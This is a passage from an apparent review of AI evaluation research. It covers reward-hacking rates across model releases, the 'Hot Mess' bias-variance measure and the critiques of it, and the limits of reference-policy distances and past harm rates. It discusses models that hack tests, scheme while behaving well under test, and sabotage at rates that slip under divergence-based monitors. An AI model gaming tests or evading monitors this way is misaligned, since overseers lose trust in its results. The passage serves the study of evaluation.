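Such a clean experiment isn't possible with language models, because developers change the training as well as the size from one release to the next. The published measurements are mixed.

*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for coding agents, found no significant trend in reward hacking over time, and among Anthropic's reasoning models the more capable ones hacked less. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' scores on visible tests with their scores on hidden tests. Strong and weak models did almost equally well on the visible tests, but the stronger ones did much better on the hidden tests, so the gap between visible and hidden scores shrank with capability, though it never reached zero.

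The opposite trend appears in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), which covers five suites of tasks for agents. Hacking generally became more common with successive releases. These are the rates on one suite, Terminal-Bench 2.1:

| Earlier model | Rate | Later model | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.49% | Claude Opus 5 | 4.48% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.49% | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.99% |
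| GPT-5.5 | 1.28% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.82% |

The Claude percentages match one, two and three cases out of 67, and the GPT percentages match one and ten out of 78. If those are the counts, only the GPT difference is hard to explain by chance. The models also had different access to the network and to the code's history, which affects how easy it is to cheat.

Training seems to matter at least as much as scale. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5 per cent of the tasks and never used an exploit, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero used exploits 13.9 per cent of the time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review, compares that figure with 0.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same family without R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. The review does not infer a general effect of scale from such rates.

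The findings probably disagree because a more capable model has less reason to cheat on tasks it can solve honestly, but is also better at finding ways to cheat on tasks it can't. On a fixed benchmark, honest solutions gradually predominate, and *EvilGenie* warns that its results come from a fixed benchmark. The balance may be different on newer and harder tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which planted exploits in 21 text games, found that a model's tendency to hack in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another. A hacking rate therefore describes a particular model on a particular set of tasks, and applying it to the next model usually means changing both the model and the tasks.

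### Consistent and inconsistent failure

Hacking is a consistent failure in which the model pursues the wrong goal and achieves it. A capable model might instead fail differently each time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) investigates which kind of failure dominates as models improve and tasks get longer.

They ran each model on the same question at least 30 times and split its error in two. Bias is the distance from the right answer to the model's central answer, and variance is the average distance from that central answer to the individual ones. For multiple-choice questions, both distances are KL divergences, and the central answer is a normalised geometric mean of the model's answer probabilities. The headline measure is the share of the error that comes from variance:

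$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance},\qquad \text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\sum\text{variance}}{\sum\text{error}}$$

A score of 0 means that every error is the same each time, and 1 means that the errors are all inconsistent.

The tasks were science and general-knowledge questions (GPQA and MMLU), software repairs checked by unit tests (SWE-bench), and questions about a model's attitude to things like being disconnected. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025.

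The clearest finding was that errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, so to control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were much less consistent but about equally accurate. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget usually made its errors slightly more consistent. Averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to their number, but an agent can't do this with actions it can't undo.

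On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, their errors were equally or less consistent, though this trend was noisy.

In a further experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step to the lowest point of a simple mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

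But in that experiment the goal was right by construction. Hägele and colleagues point out that bias has two sources:

$$\text{bias}=\text{bias}_{\text{mesa}}+\text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$$

One kind of bias is the model's average departure from its training objective, and the other is the training objective's departure from what people intended. Greater capability can shrink variance and the first kind of bias towards zero, but it does not reduce the second. One worry is that the second kind would come to dominate if the objective were badly specified. The agent that waits at the instrumental goal is an extreme case, because it fails in the same way every time and so has no variance.

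### Disputes about the measure

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, RobertM objects that measuring a share of the error doesn't show how large the error is. For example, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 counts as highly incoherent, but it almost never fails. One of the paper's researchers replied in the comments that such a model would still be preferable, because any wrong goal it pursued would vary across copies and over time.

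Both points hold, but predicting harm requires the rate of each kind of failure. Suppose one model fails 10 per cent of the time and half of its error is variance, while its successor fails 1 per cent of the time and 80 per cent of its error is variance. Consistent failures have dropped from 5 to 0.2 per cent and inconsistent ones from 5 to 0.8 per cent, so the successor has fewer of both even though its incoherence score is higher.

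RobertM also thinks the results on model size lean the other way, since consistency stayed the same or improved in most experiments. The researcher replied that this depends on how one weights the experiments. A colleague conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. In a revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

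A third disagreement is about deception. RobertM complained that the paper assumes away models that scheme. The researcher replied that a scheming model would show up as bias, because it consistently brings about an outcome nobody wanted. That is true once the model acts on its scheme, but a model that recognises tests and behaves well in them makes no errors there to divide into bias and variance.

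*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding on longer reasoning. Perhaps a short argument can support only one or two of the possible answers to a question, while a long argument can support more. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, regardless of the model. Dividing attempts at the median doesn't rule this out. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the single score lumps together failures with different causes and remedies.

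The most damaging objection came in October 2026. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) examines runs in which the model simply names an answer. There, the geometric mean lands almost entirely on the most common answer. Let p be the share of attempts that give the right answer and m the share that give the most common one. Up to a constant factor, the bias term is then m − p and the variance is 1 − m:

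| Right answer | One wrong answer, always the same | Bias term | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 40% | 60% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| 60% | 40% | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 99% | 1% | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |

Once the right answer is the most common one, all the remaining error counts as variance, even if every wrong answer is the same. A larger model answers more questions correctly most of the time, so its incoherence score can rise for this reason alone. The largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models are less coherent than the smallest by the original measure, but the largest model in every family is more coherent by all four alternative measures in the paper.

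This removes much of the support for the claim about size. It probably doesn't explain the finding on longer reasoning, since models get those questions wrong more often, which should lower the score if anything. So there is still reasonable evidence that long runs tend to go wrong in varied ways, which gives evaluators of agents a reason to repeat each run many times.

### When the reference is the weaker model

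A policy distance has a different weakness. It uses the reference's behaviour as the ideal, but a stronger model is useful largely because it behaves differently from the reference.

If a reference policy answers a question correctly with probability p, the KL divergence between it and the nearest policy that always answers correctly is −ln p, which grows as p shrinks. For a question that the reference gets right once in a million tries, the divergence is 13.8 nats. A model that keeps the reference's ordinary answers but raises the probability of sabotage from one in a million to one in a hundred has a divergence of only 0.08 nats. On hard problems, a limit on divergence low enough to exclude the sabotage would therefore also exclude a model that always answers correctly, and the conflict gets worse as the gap in ability between the model and the reference widens.

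Action agreement with a person has the same problem. Suppose a person makes the right choice in 90 per cent of two-way decisions. A model that copies all the person's choices, including the mistakes, agrees 100 per cent of the time, while a model that is right 99 per cent of the time agrees in only 89 to 91 per cent of cases. To tell the more accurate model's improvements from errors or sabotage, the evaluator has to know who was right when the model and the person disagree, which tends to happen in the cases the person finds hardest.

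Pan and colleagues tested how well a policy's distance from a weaker, trusted policy detects problematic behaviour. They chose a small or medium-sized network with acceptable results as the trusted policy and measured how far other policies' action probabilities were from its own. A good detector scores a problematic policy higher than an acceptable one nearly every time, while chance would do so half the time. The average distance did this 89 per cent of the time on one traffic task but only 45 per cent on the pandemic task. The range of distances over a run did it 88 per cent of the time on the pandemic task but only 57 per cent on another traffic task. Every detector they tried came close to chance or worse on at least one task. The exact figures are uncertain because each task had only 10 to 23 policies, but nobody could have known in advance which distance to use.

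A developer can replace the reference with each new generation, which keeps each distance small. But the distances can add up, so ten successive changes with a total variation distance of 0.05 each can produce a model that is 0.5 from the first. Someone also has to establish that each new reference is safe before it replaces the old one, and the distance between the two can't show that.

### When past rates stop applying

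An outcome measure may find little harm from a weak model because the model rarely attempts harm or because its attempts usually fail. The probability of harm is roughly the chance that a model attempts a harmful act times the chance that the attempt succeeds. Suppose a model attempts the act once in 1,000 uses and succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. The harm then occurs once in ten million uses, and 10,000 tests would almost certainly show none. If its successor is equally inclined to attempt the act but succeeds half the time, the harm occurs once in 2,000 uses, or 5,000 times as often.

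The statistical limit from a clean test applies only to the model tested, in the settings tested. It doesn't help once new abilities change the model or new permissions change the settings.

Researchers disagree about whether trends can fill the gap. The researcher who defended *The Hot Mess of AI* argued that scaling laws often extrapolate reliably from toy systems to intelligent models, and expects measured trends to predict the errors of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. Pan and colleagues concluded from the phase transitions they observed that extrapolating trends is not enough to ensure safety. The two views conflict less than they appear to, because the quantity a system is trained on can improve smoothly while another quantity changes abruptly. In the three-situation example, the last step of optimisation raises the proxy reward from 0.99 to 1 and drops the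 true reward from 0.97 to −1. A developer who plotted only the proxy reward would see a smooth curve, and even plotting the true reward up to that step would give no warning of the drop.

If evaluators count attempts separately from successes, a past rate stays informative for longer as models become more capable, because it includes attempts that failed for lack of skill. But a model can attempt only what it recognises as possible. The small networks in the motorway simulation had learned to merge, so they made no failed attempts to block the slip road.
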